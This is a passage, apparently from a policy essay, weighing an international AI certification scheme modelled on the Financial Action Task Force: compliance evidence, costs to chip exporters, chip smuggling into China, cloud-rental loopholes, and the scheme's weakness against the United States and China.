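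There is some evidence that governments respond to this kind of pressure. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks and investors take notice. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the task force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But complying partly means passing laws, and the task force assesses separately whether those laws work.

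Chip exporters would lose sales, and poor countries without a regulator might lose access to AI, though the offer to monitor companies on a country's behalf would help. Leaks would be harder to stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. A developer in an uncertified country could also rent chips in a certified one unless the rules covered cloud use.

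The sanction is weakest against the countries that matter most. The United States controls much of the technology in advanced chips, and China is building its own supply chain, so neither has much to fear from losing a certificate. Trager and colleagues warn that if one key market leaves, others could follow or weaken the rules. A large member can also use trade pressure against the agreement, as the United States did in 2025 when it threatened supporters of the shipping charge.
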